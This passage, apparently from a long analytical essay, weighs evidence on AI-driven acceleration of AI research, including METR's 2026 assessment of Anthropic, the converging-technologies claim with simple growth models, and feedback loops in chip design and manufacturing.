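Forethought replies that AI researchers would first invent a way to learn from as few examples as people need. A program trained to play chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method worked for both games, so a method developed on digital tasks might also work in a factory. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience in each job to learn from. Companies might refuse to share such recordings with an AI developer that could sell the resulting skills to their competitors, though Forethought expects competition to gradually reduce their resistance.

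Forethought does expect data to slow AI research somewhat. Once AI surpasses human experts, it can no longer improve by copying them and has to construct better examples itself. It will also have less material to learn from about its own inventions than about older ones, because people have written millions of explanations and programs about the transformer and none about whatever replaces it. Forethought would be surprised if these problems made a software explosion take more than twice as long. It argues that the explosion would still accelerate, because the problems make every stage harder by about the same proportion.

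That argument works for proportional delays but not for fixed ones. If three rounds of development would take 12, 6 and 3 months, a 50% delay lengthens them to 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each round still takes half as long as the last. If each round instead has to wait six months for results from the outside world, the rounds take 18, 12 and 9 months, and no later round can take less than six months.

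Reed's examples mostly involve fixed delays. AI research has fewer of these than most work because researchers can get experimental results within the data centre, so a lack of data should delay other skills more than AI research.

### Losses at every step

Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, expects many small losses, rather than one decisive bottleneck, to slow AI progress. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but thinks progress over the next few years will look more linear than exponential.

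Part of Lambert's reason is that AI is best at improving a single measurable score, such as how well a model predicts text. A better score doesn't guarantee a more useful model, and the best researchers are valuable because they can make many improvements work together. He estimates that the last 1–3% of performance accounts for more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about software that automatically searched for better model designs, but the software never changed his job.

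Some of the gain from AI agents is also lost when one person has to manage many of them. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some can use 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Company leaders also have to decide which projects get the chips, and Lambert doubts that they would hand billions of dollars' worth of computing to AI without human oversight.

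He offers experience rather than measurements, and some of these losses would shrink if AI could choose its own tasks. A loop can also sustain itself despite some losses. In Burtsev's model, a 20% loss would cut a reproduction number of 1.5 to 1.2, still above the 1 needed to sustain the loop, but a 40% loss would cut it to 0.9. Losses matter most if they increase as companies add agents, as Lambert expects, because a growing loop could then start to fade.

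Genewein and colleagues write that AI capabilities under recursive improvement "could explode", "taper out relatively quickly", or do anything in between, and that forecasters have no historical precedent to fit their models to. Like Ord, they expect runaway growth to level off, but they consider it unknown when this would happen in AI research. They recommend tracking how much of the research AI does and which constraints are slowing that research.

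Even if the feedback loop faded with a fixed number of chips, progress would continue because companies keep adding chips. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, according to Genewein and colleagues. If σ were 0.5 and labour unlimited, research effort would rise in proportion to computing power, and the pace of AI research would depend on how quickly the world could make more chips.

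## The speed-up measured at AI companies in 2026

Despite these possible limits, progress at Anthropic sped up in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They examined test scores for released and unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and records of how much more efficient pretraining and reinforcement learning had become. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let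 it use AI models for free, mostly to analyse data.

METR had reason to expect a smaller effect. Ideas get harder to find and much of AI's progress comes from more computing power, so a marked acceleration would probably require an unusually large increase in some other input. Team members still disagree about the evidence, but most of those who worked on the project now believe the pace has roughly doubled.

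### How much faster

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It found that they had since been rising 1.9 times as fast, so a company that used to gain 10 points a year would now gain 19. The result depends on how the analysis treats the data:

| Analysis | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
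|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of benchmarks, models and methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within the main analysis. METR's overall judgement also allows for other doubts and draws on evidence that isn't public.

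METR gives two possible reasons why the figure falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. The AECI may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look faster. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the benchmarks less than its rivals do, so the combined data understate its progress.

Toby Ord raises a different objection, which Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, calls the strongest she has seen. Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. If 5 of the 19 points in the example came from such a jump, the underlying pace would be 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one. Ord's estimate is also about 1.4. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* similarly suggested that Mythos Preview might have used more computing power than the trend would predict, in which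 case later models could return to a slower pace.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That doesn't fully answer Ord, because computing power can grow at the same average rate but in large jumps. The later models are better evidence, because adding them should have lowered the estimate if progress had returned to its old pace after Mythos. Instead, the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document that Anthropic published with that model, gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

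Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tried to check the result with public data. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, it would have risen by about 20% without AI, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

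The public can follow only part of the reasoning. METR first looked for causes other than AI. It ruled out training compute and also considered explanations such as rapid hiring, new data or a research breakthrough. According to Rodriguez, these could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. METR says causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, so the 80% applies to the pace in October 2026, not to the whole year.

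The timing also fits, since the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Researchers told METR that AI had greatly sped up their areas, and one credited promising discoveries to being able to "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Most of the help was of this kind, with people in charge of the research, but there were early signs that Claude could make larger contributions by itself in several parts of the training process.

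None of this is enough to distinguish 80% from, say, 50%. If a new coding tool and a new training method arrived in the same month, employees who used both would find it hard to say how much each helped. The 80% figure therefore depends heavily on evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version.

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, ETV Bharat reported. METR says that even the full evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

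Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues that METR was persuaded by the redacted part of the case, not by the public benchmark analysis that critics are attacking. He may be right, but outsiders can't test the redacted argument. METR's researchers did see the redacted material and became more confident in the doubling, which is some evidence that the doubling is real.

METR saw no sign that algorithms, training compute, chips for experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

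### Errors in both directions

The AECI covers tasks that a program or another model can grade. An AI system could improve quickly on these tasks but much more slowly on work without a clear right answer, such as deciding which research project to fund. METR also mentions that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to the normal pace would look like an acceleration.

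METR could also have underestimated the change. Some growth rates have risen again recently, and AI is taking over more research tasks. Benchmarks can miss progress too. METR notes that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not risen much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

Tests also become less useful as models approach the highest possible score. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that its most concrete tests of research tasks had started to reach this point, which made it less confident about its own rate of acceleration. On 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the research abilities of public models were also increasingly hard to measure.

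### What employees report

Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model in October estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That is twice the gain they reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

METR regards these numbers as very weak evidence because they came from informal polls on the company's messaging service, Slack, that people answered with little effort. A faster employee also doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

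Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that even a fourfold gain, taken literally, would mean AI helps the company as much as if each employee could do four hours of work in every hour, including thinking and meetings. In April 2026, Redwood considered this very unlikely.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, nevertheless argues that a gain of about tenfold is what METR's result implies. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. Her argument has three steps:

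1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each normally contributes half, and only the methods speed up, they have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. Better methods require both research labour and chips for experiments. If these matter equally and the chips don't change, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, which is four to nine times.
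3. Faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner. After several months at the faster pace, the necessary increase in labour might be about tenfold.

The result closely matches the staff's estimate, but both numbers are very uncertain. Cotra's second step assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of exactly 1. With a σ of 0.5 and equal weights on labour and chips, research effort can at most double, so AI labour could not make methods improve three times as fast. If AI did triple the rate of improvement at Anthropic, either σ is well above 0.5 there or labour matters more than chips.

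### Anthropic's changing account

Anthropic measures how fast its models improve and how much of its research is done by AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had contributed.

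According to a post on the blog thezvi, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The trend may not continue so smoothly, because Anthropic presumably gave Claude the easiest work first.

A 26% share would not double the pace of research by itself. If this work used to take 26% of employees' time and now took none, they could do about 1.35 times as much as before. People still supervise Claude, so the real gain from this source should be smaller, and most of the acceleration must come from AI's help with research that people lead.

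Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress in AI capabilities, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have before AI contributed much. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling the pace of progress is a much higher standard than doubling each researcher's productivity.

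Anthropic's statements about this threshold changed quickly:

- In August, its Risk Report said that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2".
- In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.
- On 26 October, its share prospectus warned that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, an amended prospectus said that this had already occurred in the past and that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.
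- On 9 November, the system card for Mythos 5.2 said that this model had not met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain.
- On 10 November, a second amendment said that Anthropic had met it.

Anthropic's models were closer to the threshold than the August statement suggested. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had crossed it by 15 July. METR calculated that the figures in the private version of the report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by that date. The exact date matters little, because the measurements are too uncertain to distinguish an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of 2.

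The two November statements are compatible because the system card concerns one model and the prospectus concerns the company's direction. Anthropic based its decision "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models, and its policy allows this. Benchmarks can show an acceleration only after researchers have done the work that caused it, so a company that waits for clear results may take precautions too late.

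A forecast is also harder to check than a test score. Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share.

Anthropic's incentives don't clearly favour saying either that it has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't. A company that crosses it is expected to strengthen its security, monitor AI development thoroughly and run more demanding tests for dangerous behaviour. But faster research could also appeal to investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original prospectus as saying that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it.

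### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI made a similar claim about its own research on 6 September in *Research acceleration* (2026). It said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and choose what to study. OpenAI aims to have a more independent AI researcher by March 2028.

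This claim uses a different standard from the roughly flat 15-minute limit that Ramez Naam found for 80% success without help, so the two don't necessarily conflict. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), in Help Net Security, reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Even if the agents had succeeded at every task of that length, they would have completed fewer than half without help, far below the 80% that Naam used.

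OpenAI's claim is still evidence of substantial help, but its announcement does not show how much faster its models are improving. The company has not allowed an investigation like METR's at Anthropic.

### Why the public trend looks steady

The best public models have not followed the pattern that METR found at Anthropic. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the top score on its Capabilities Index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The rate from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was similar, at about 16 points a year. Epoch did find that the top score began to rise about 90% faster earlier, after April 2024, but the pace hardly changed after October 2025.

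One possible explanation is that companies keep their best models to themselves, but this can hide an acceleration for long only if the delay before release keeps growing. If a company releases every model exactly four months after training it, the public sees the same acceleration four months later. Suppose instead that public and internal scores start level, and over a year public scores rise steadily by 14 points and internal scores by 28. By the end of the year, the best public model is only as good as the company's best model was six months earlier.

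Gaps of that size are possible, since Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months. But unreleased models can explain only part of the difference, because the Haiku 5.5 system card reported a 1.7-fold acceleration without the newest of them.

Catching up with the leader could explain more. The Epoch trend follows whichever company has the best model, while the AECI analysis follows one company. If Anthropic had stayed 10 points behind the leader and then drew level over one year, it would have gained 24 points while the leader gained 14. Anthropic's progress would have become about 1.7 times as fast without any change in the public trend. Catching up also fits METR's lower estimate of 1.4 times, which included every developer's models.

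Forecasting AI Futures suggests that Anthropic may optimise its models more heavily for the benchmarks it uses internally, which would raise its scores above Epoch's independent ones.

These explanations lead to different predictions. A company can't keep catching up once it has the best model, so if Anthropic was mainly catching up, its progress should slow to roughly the pace of the leading models. If it is mainly holding back better models, the public trend should become steeper when it releases them. The releases of 2027 should show which explanation matters more, unless companies extend their delays.

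### Shorter intervals or larger steps

Doubled progress, like a shorter doubling time, need not mean more frequent generations. If a company used to release a model 14 points better than the last one every 12 months, it could double its pace in several ways:

| Months between generations | Points gained per generation |
|---|---|
| 6 | 14 |
| 8 | about 19 |
| 12 | 28 |

The AECI measures progress per year, so it can't distinguish these cases. The completion dates of Anthropic's unreleased models don't settle the question either.

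While pretraining still takes about three months, a mix of shorter intervals between generations and larger improvements in each one seems most likely. In the earlier example, AI cut a cycle from seven and a half months to about five, so generations arrived one and a half times as often. Doubling the pace of progress would also require each generation to improve about a third more than before. Cheaper experiments could help by giving researchers more good ideas to include in each training run.

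Rodriguez writes that two years of progress now takes one year and, if the acceleration continues, could later take six months, then three months, then six weeks. METR said it could not rule out much faster progress within six months. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, said he had been seriously wrong.

One year at a faster pace doesn't show that further doublings will follow. In Cotra's model, AI has to add more and more research labour to keep progress at twice its old rate, because ideas get harder to find. If AI's contribution stayed at tenfold, the pace would gradually fall back, much as self-amplification fades in Burtsev's model when research gets harder.

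Even if progress kept accelerating, two years of progress in six weeks could not come from a new base model that takes three months to train.

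## The claim that converging technologies speed each other up

The claim about converging technologies is that different industries speed up each other's progress, whereas the feedback in AI research happens mostly within one industry. Most well-known versions of the claim date from 2000 to 2005 and came from people who were forecasting or planning research, not measuring how fast technologies improve.

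### GNR and NBIC

In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in Wired called *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He grouped genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics under the letters GNR. The Register (2000) reported that his main concern was destructive self-replication, and that he thought these technologies were more dangerous than twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction. This claim is about a danger the three fields share, and it could be true even if none of them sped up the others.

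The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same three letters in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), as part of what he called the law of accelerating returns, but he was far more hopeful. *Technology Assessment on Converging Technologies* (Berloznik, Casert and colleagues, 2006), a study for the European Parliament, quotes his forecast that by the mid-2040s the non-biological part of human intelligence would be billions of times more capable than the biological part. The study notes that such forecasts assume computing power will keep growing as it has. On that assumption, the acceleration starts in computing and spreads to the other fields, rather than coming from the fields speeding each other up.

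The American government's version came from a workshop that the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce held in December 2001. Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited its report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), which popularized the acronym NBIC. The participants expected fast connections between brains and machines to transform factory work and control cars. They also expected control over the genetics of people, animals and crops, and one contributor imagined a new sense that would let people "gulp down" a whole book. The report put its main list of benefits 10 to 20 years away, or about 2022 at the latest, but brain interfaces have not transformed factory work.

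The causal argument behind NBIC starts from the fact that chips, cells and materials all consist of atoms and molecules. Anyone who can engineer at that scale can, in principle, work on all of them with related methods. Nordmann (2004), in *Converging Technologies*, the report of a 25-member expert group for the European Commission, sets out how three of the fields could help one another:

| Field giving help | To nanotechnology | To biotechnology | To information technology |
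|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | – | imaging, probes and sensors | smaller components |
| Biotechnology | ways to recognise cells and carry molecules to them | – | computing based on DNA |
| Information technology | precise control when making tiny patterns | models of complex processes | – |

The entries link every pair of fields in a loop, but some links are much stronger than others. Chipmakers already used computers to make tiny patterns and used the patterns to make better computers. Nordmann, however, described DNA-based computing as something biotechnology "promises to enable", so a loop between biotechnology and computing that depended on it did not yet exist.

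### The European reply

Nordmann's group accepted that the fields could help one another but did not think they would converge by themselves. It defined converging technologies as ones that "enable each other in the pursuit of a common goal", so someone first has to choose the goal. The goal was human performance at the American workshop, and health and safe food systems in a Canadian report. A Norwegian researcher suggested making waters produce more salmon, with economics and salmon genetics among the converging fields. The group proposed that Europeans openly debate which goals to choose, and listed treating obesity and processing human language by computer as possibilities.

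The group did not draw out what this implies for speed. If links between technologies form where somebody pays for them, their strength depends on the goal. For example, a research institute at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology combined nanotechnology, robotics and bioengineering to develop a protective suit for soldiers. The suit could fully succeed without helping anyone build the next computer or robot.

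The group also doubted that engineering from the molecule upwards could solve every problem. It argued that thinking and social behaviour depend partly on how people grow up together, and that some people who hoped for mental enhancement underestimated how complex thinking is.

Later reviewers were more sceptical about the idea's origins. The OECD's *Challenges and Opportunities for Innovation through Technology* (2014) calls NBIC "originally a visioning exercise" and not an observation of a trend in research. It also cites a European project's argument that NBIC was mainly a way to win funding for nanotechnology. Berloznik and colleagues found actual research "much more mundane" than the visions, and advised politicians to stop assuming exponential development. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to ask for evidence of each causal link separately, though it does not make the links false,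 and the one between computers and chipmaking was real.

### Tools, products and feedback

People use "convergence" for at least three different things, and only one of them is a feedback loop.

Fields may share tools. Biologists and materials scientists both simulate molecules on computers, and both get more done when computers improve, even if neither field helps improve computers in return.

Several fields may also contribute to one product. At Lund University in Sweden, researchers from surgery, physics, electrical measurement, cognitive science and other departments worked on an artificial hand that would take commands from the brain and return a sense of touch. A better hand helps its user, but it doesn't necessarily speed up work in any of those departments.

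In mutual acceleration, an advance in one field speeds up a second field, and the resulting advance in the second speeds up the first. Only this kind of convergence could shorten the time between AI generations through feedback.

Much of the evidence people offer for convergence concerns products. Ienca (2024), writing with Dirk Helbing of ETH Zurich, argues that the potential Roco described is starting to materialise in nearly every area of life. Their examples include electricity grids that use AI to match supply and demand, drones that monitor crops, and pills with sensors that record whether a patient has taken them. These are real cases of computing improving energy, farming and medicine, but they are not evidence that those fields improve computing in return.

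### Two technologies that help each other

A small model shows how much it matters whether the help returns. Let x be the level of computing and y the level of biotechnology, on any suitable scale. The yearly improvements in each, written x′ and y′, are:

x′ = ax + by

y′ = cx + dy

The numbers a and d give the growth rate that each field would have alone. The help that biotechnology gives computing is b, and the help that computing gives biotechnology is c. Suppose that a is 0.5 and d is 0.1, so that computing alone doubles about every 17 months and biotechnology alone about every seven years. (These values are for illustration, not estimates.)

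If each field helps the other, both eventually grow at the same rate, g. Replacing x′ with gx and y′ with gy, and then eliminating x and y, gives:

(g − a) × (g − d) = b × c

When b is 0.1 and c is 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.02. The solution is g ≈ 0.545, because 0.045 × 0.445 is about 0.02. The table gives the long-run growth rate of the faster field in this and other cases.

| Help from biotechnology to computing (b) | Help from computing to biotechnology (c) | Growth rate | Doubling time in months |
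|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 16.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 16.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.545 | 15.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 9.9 |

In the first row, computing helps biotechnology without being helped in return. Computing still doubles every 17 months, and biotechnology speeds up from doubling every seven years until it matches that rate. Someone looking only at biotechnology could easily mistake this acceleration for feedback between the fields.

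In the second row, only biotechnology helps the other field. If both fields start at the same level, computing ends up 2.25 times as advanced as it would have been without that help. This puts it permanently a little over a year and a half ahead, but its doubling time returns to 17 months because biotechnology grows too slowly to keep adding much to a faster-growing field.

The faster field's long-run growth rate rises only if each field helps the other, and weak help raises it very little. With b at 0.1 and c at 0.2, the doubling time falls by just over a month. The effect depends on the product of b and c, so very strong help in one direction can make up for weak help in the other, but not for a complete lack of it. The same applies to a longer loop, such as from computers to robots to chip factories and back to computers, where one missing link removes the effect.

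Even the strongest loop in the table produces ordinary exponential growth. The doubling time is shorter than before, but it stays constant. For it to keep shrinking, progress in each field would have to raise the other's percentage growth rate. If the two fields start level, and doubling either one doubles the other's growth rate, the result is the power equation with a growth exponent p of 2, as in Yudkowsky's series of halving intervals. So "technologies speed each other up" could mean a single increase in the growth rate or an endless series of increases, and only the endless series could make cycles ever shorter. The feedback would also have to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which this model leaves out.

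### The slowest link

The calculation assumes that help arrives immediately. In practice, a biological discovery might take years to become a material, and the material might take years more to reach a chip factory. If the delays around the whole loop add up to a certain number of years, the equation becomes:

(g − a) × (g − d) = b × c × e^(−g × delay)

For the strongest loop, with b and c both at 0.5, the results are:

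| Total delay around the loop, in years | Growth rate | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 13.2 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 0.504 | 16.5 |

A ten-year delay removes almost all of the benefit. By the time the help arrives, computing has grown about 150-fold without it, so help based on the old level of computing is small in comparison.

The longest delay in the loop limits how fast it can compound. If a new chip takes one year to reach biologists, and their discoveries take nine years to reach chip factories, making the first step ten times faster shortens the loop only from 10 years to 9.1. The OECD describes several obstacles that could lengthen such delays: scientists need new instruments and technicians who can use them, companies have to settle who owns the inventions, and someone has to build the production lines. AI could help with the instruments,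 but it would help less with the negotiations or the construction.

### Links between laboratories

A group can sustain growth that none of its members could sustain alone. Burtsev shows this for AI laboratories that learn from each other. Each laboratory has its own reproduction number, R, and a separate number for each of the other laboratories, which measures how much of the other's improvement it turns into its own progress. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.8, so that a head start in either one would fade. If each also gains 0.3 from the other's improvements, the reproduction number for the pair is 0.8 + 0.3, or 1.1, and the head start grows as the laboratories learn from each other.

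In general, two laboratories with R below 1 can amplify each other's progress if the product of the two transfers exceeds (1 − R of the first) × (1 − R of the second). In the example, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which is greater than 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If one laboratory learned from the other but gave nothing back, the product would be zero and both would stay below the threshold.

Burtsev also compares two imaginary groups of three laboratories. In the open group, the laboratories exchange many improvements, and each has an R below 1. In the closed group, the leader has an R of exactly 1 but exchanges little. The open group takes 2.8 years to get from one level of capability to a much higher one, and the closed group takes 6.1 years, even though the open group puts in 20% less effort and waits longer for each improvement to take effect. He chose all these values to illustrate the mechanism.

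Applying the result to technologies is an analogy. Burtsev's laboratories all do the same kind of work, so one can often use another's training method with few changes. A chipmaker can't use a new drug, and can use a new protein only after somebody has made it part of a manufacturing process. That conversion weakens and delays the transfer. Burtsev uses delays of about four months to a year, but links between industries can take much longer. Even so, the mathematics supports the conclusion that several technologies might accelerate together even if none could sustain its own acceleration.

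### What patents and publications show

Researchers who study convergence usually count what two fields share, such as citations, authors, journals and keywords. These counts can show that knowledge moves between fields, but they don't measure how much faster anyone works as a result.

In *Patent citation analysis in a novel field of technology*, Meyer traced citations from nanotechnology patents to nanoscience papers. He found few, although nanotechnology was well connected to science compared with other fields. Patents cite papers for legal as well as scientific reasons, and engineers use a lot of knowledge they never cite, so a low count doesn't prove that little knowledge moved from science to technology. But Meyer's result doesn't support the idea that large numbers of discoveries were quickly becoming inventions. It also covers only the link between science and technology within one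 field, and feedback between fields requires further links.

A broader study of NBIC, written by Christopher Coenen for the German parliament's technology assessment office, found that publication data showed fields converging in a number of research areas, according to Nanowerk (2008). However, Nanowerk's *The debate about converging technologies* reports that there had been only isolated attempts to examine the fields systematically, because most work on convergence had dealt with definitions and ideology.

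None of these findings shows mutual acceleration. If two fields double in size and each researcher cites the other field as often as before, the number of citations between the fields doubles even though they are no more closely connected. A rising share of such citations would be better evidence of contact, but it could still come entirely from biologists citing new software, even if biology did nothing to advance computing.

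A proper test would trace one improvement through the feedback loop. Suppose a new method in nanotechnology makes chips 10% cheaper. Researchers would need to estimate how much the cheaper chips sped up later work in nanotechnology, how long that took, and how much of the gain reached the next generation of chips. They would also have to separate this effect from growth in spending, since Nordmann's point about chosen goals implies that governments may fund several fields at once and so make them all advance together. In the two-technology model, faster growth in the field that was already fastest would be stronger evidence of feedback than a slower field catching up, which one-way help can explain.

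The most promising place to look for this feedback is where one field contributes directly to another. The OECD describes a Japanese programme that combined light-based and electronic components in advanced chips. Optics and materials science help improve computers there, and the people who design optical parts and materials can then use the better computers. This feedback depends on chipmaking, where engineers have recorded costs and performance for decades.

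## Chip design and chip manufacturing

Better chips make it possible to train and run better AI, and AI can help engineers design and make better chips. But a factory has to manufacture a new design before AI developers can use it, so this feedback takes much longer than feedback through software.

### Three loops with different delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, distinguishes the software loop from two slower ones. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print their circuits. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories.

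| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about three months to train a new model | 50% | about a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | months to bring new technology into factories, and many months to make the chips | 65% | about a millionfold |
| Chip production | years to build factories | 80% | about 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

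Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call these numbers very rough, and the percentages ignore obstacles such as regulation and war.

They expect AI to take over software research first because it happens entirely on computers and AI companies can record their own work as training data. Much of the knowledge in chipmaking is held at other companies, where experienced researchers pass it on to apprentices. Chipmaking experiments also need physical materials, and chip production needs capable robots.

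The slower loops matter because their gains multiply those from software. Software and chip technology together could increase effective computing power by 18 orders of magnitude, and adding chip production could bring the total to 23. The slower loops also seem more likely to accelerate. In the past, each doubling of research on computer hardware yielded roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. In production, doubling the number of robots can double the rate at which they build more, and improving the robots raises the return further. AI progress could therefore accelerate even if the software loop would fade on its own. Forethought estimates a 75% chance of acceleration from software and chip technology together, and a 90% chance from all three loops.

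A strong feedback loop can still be slow if its delay is long. In Burtsev's model, a head start takes at least 23 months to double with a reproduction number of 3 and a delay of three years, but it can double in ten months with a reproduction number of only 1.5 and a delay of six months. One of Forethought's scenarios follows this pattern, with a rapid software explosion that stalls after about a thousandfold gain, after which progress depends on slower improvements in chips and factories.

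### From a design to a data centre

Chip companies rarely publish exact lead times, and these differ from one chip to another. For an advanced AI chip, the usual durations are roughly:

| Step | Duration | What AI labour could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Design and verification | one to two years | most of the work |
| Making masks, the patterned plates for printing circuits | several weeks | preparing the patterns |
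| Wafer processing | three to five months | queues and the search for faults |
| Packaging and testing | one to two months | planning tests and finding faults |
| Installation | weeks to months | planning and setting up software |

Engineers describe in code what the chip should do, then verify the code by simulating the chip or proving that parts of it behave correctly. They turn the code into a layout of components and wires. They then send the finished layout to the factory, a step called tape-out.

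The factory builds the circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Machines add material, print a pattern and etch away what isn't needed, repeating this through hundreds of steps. More AI labour can't speed up the chemistry, and the layers have to be made one after another. Wafers also spend a lot of time waiting for machines, which better scheduling could reduce. But factories keep their most expensive machines as busy as possible, which makes the queues longer.

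Packaging joins the processor to its memory and connects both to the rest of the system. Installing the chips in a data centre can then take only weeks if the building, cooling and electricity are ready. If the first chips contain a serious fault, the company has to correct the design and make the chips again, which can add several months.

*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) dates the tape-outs of three of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, to August 2020, September 2021 and October 2022. Google announced the chips publicly 36, 27 and 19 months later. Manufacturing probably took less time than this, because Google can revise a design after tape-out or use the chips itself before announcing them.

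### The dispute over automated layout

Google's AlphaChip is the best-known attempt to automate part of chip design. It places macros, the large blocks on a chip such as memory arrays, and learns by trial and error to keep wires short and avoid crowding. Its developers claimed in Nature in 2021 that it took less than six hours to produce layouts at least as good as human ones. According to Dean and the project's leaders, Goldie and Mirhoseini, Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in the earliest of three TPUs, its AI chips, 15 in the next and 25 in the latest.

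Igor Markov, a specialist in chip design, disputed the Nature paper in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* in November 2024. The Nature paper said that AlphaChip cut "days or weeks to hours" but didn't break this down by stage, so the old time might have included waiting or changes to the design. The six-hour figure also left out the time spent training AlphaChip on 20 other blocks. The paper gave no results on public test designs, so outsiders could not check its results.

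Goldie and colleagues reply that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that Nature investigated the complaints and upheld the paper. They also object to the main outside test of AlphaChip, in which the program had no practice on earlier chips and used a twentieth as many processes to collect training experience.

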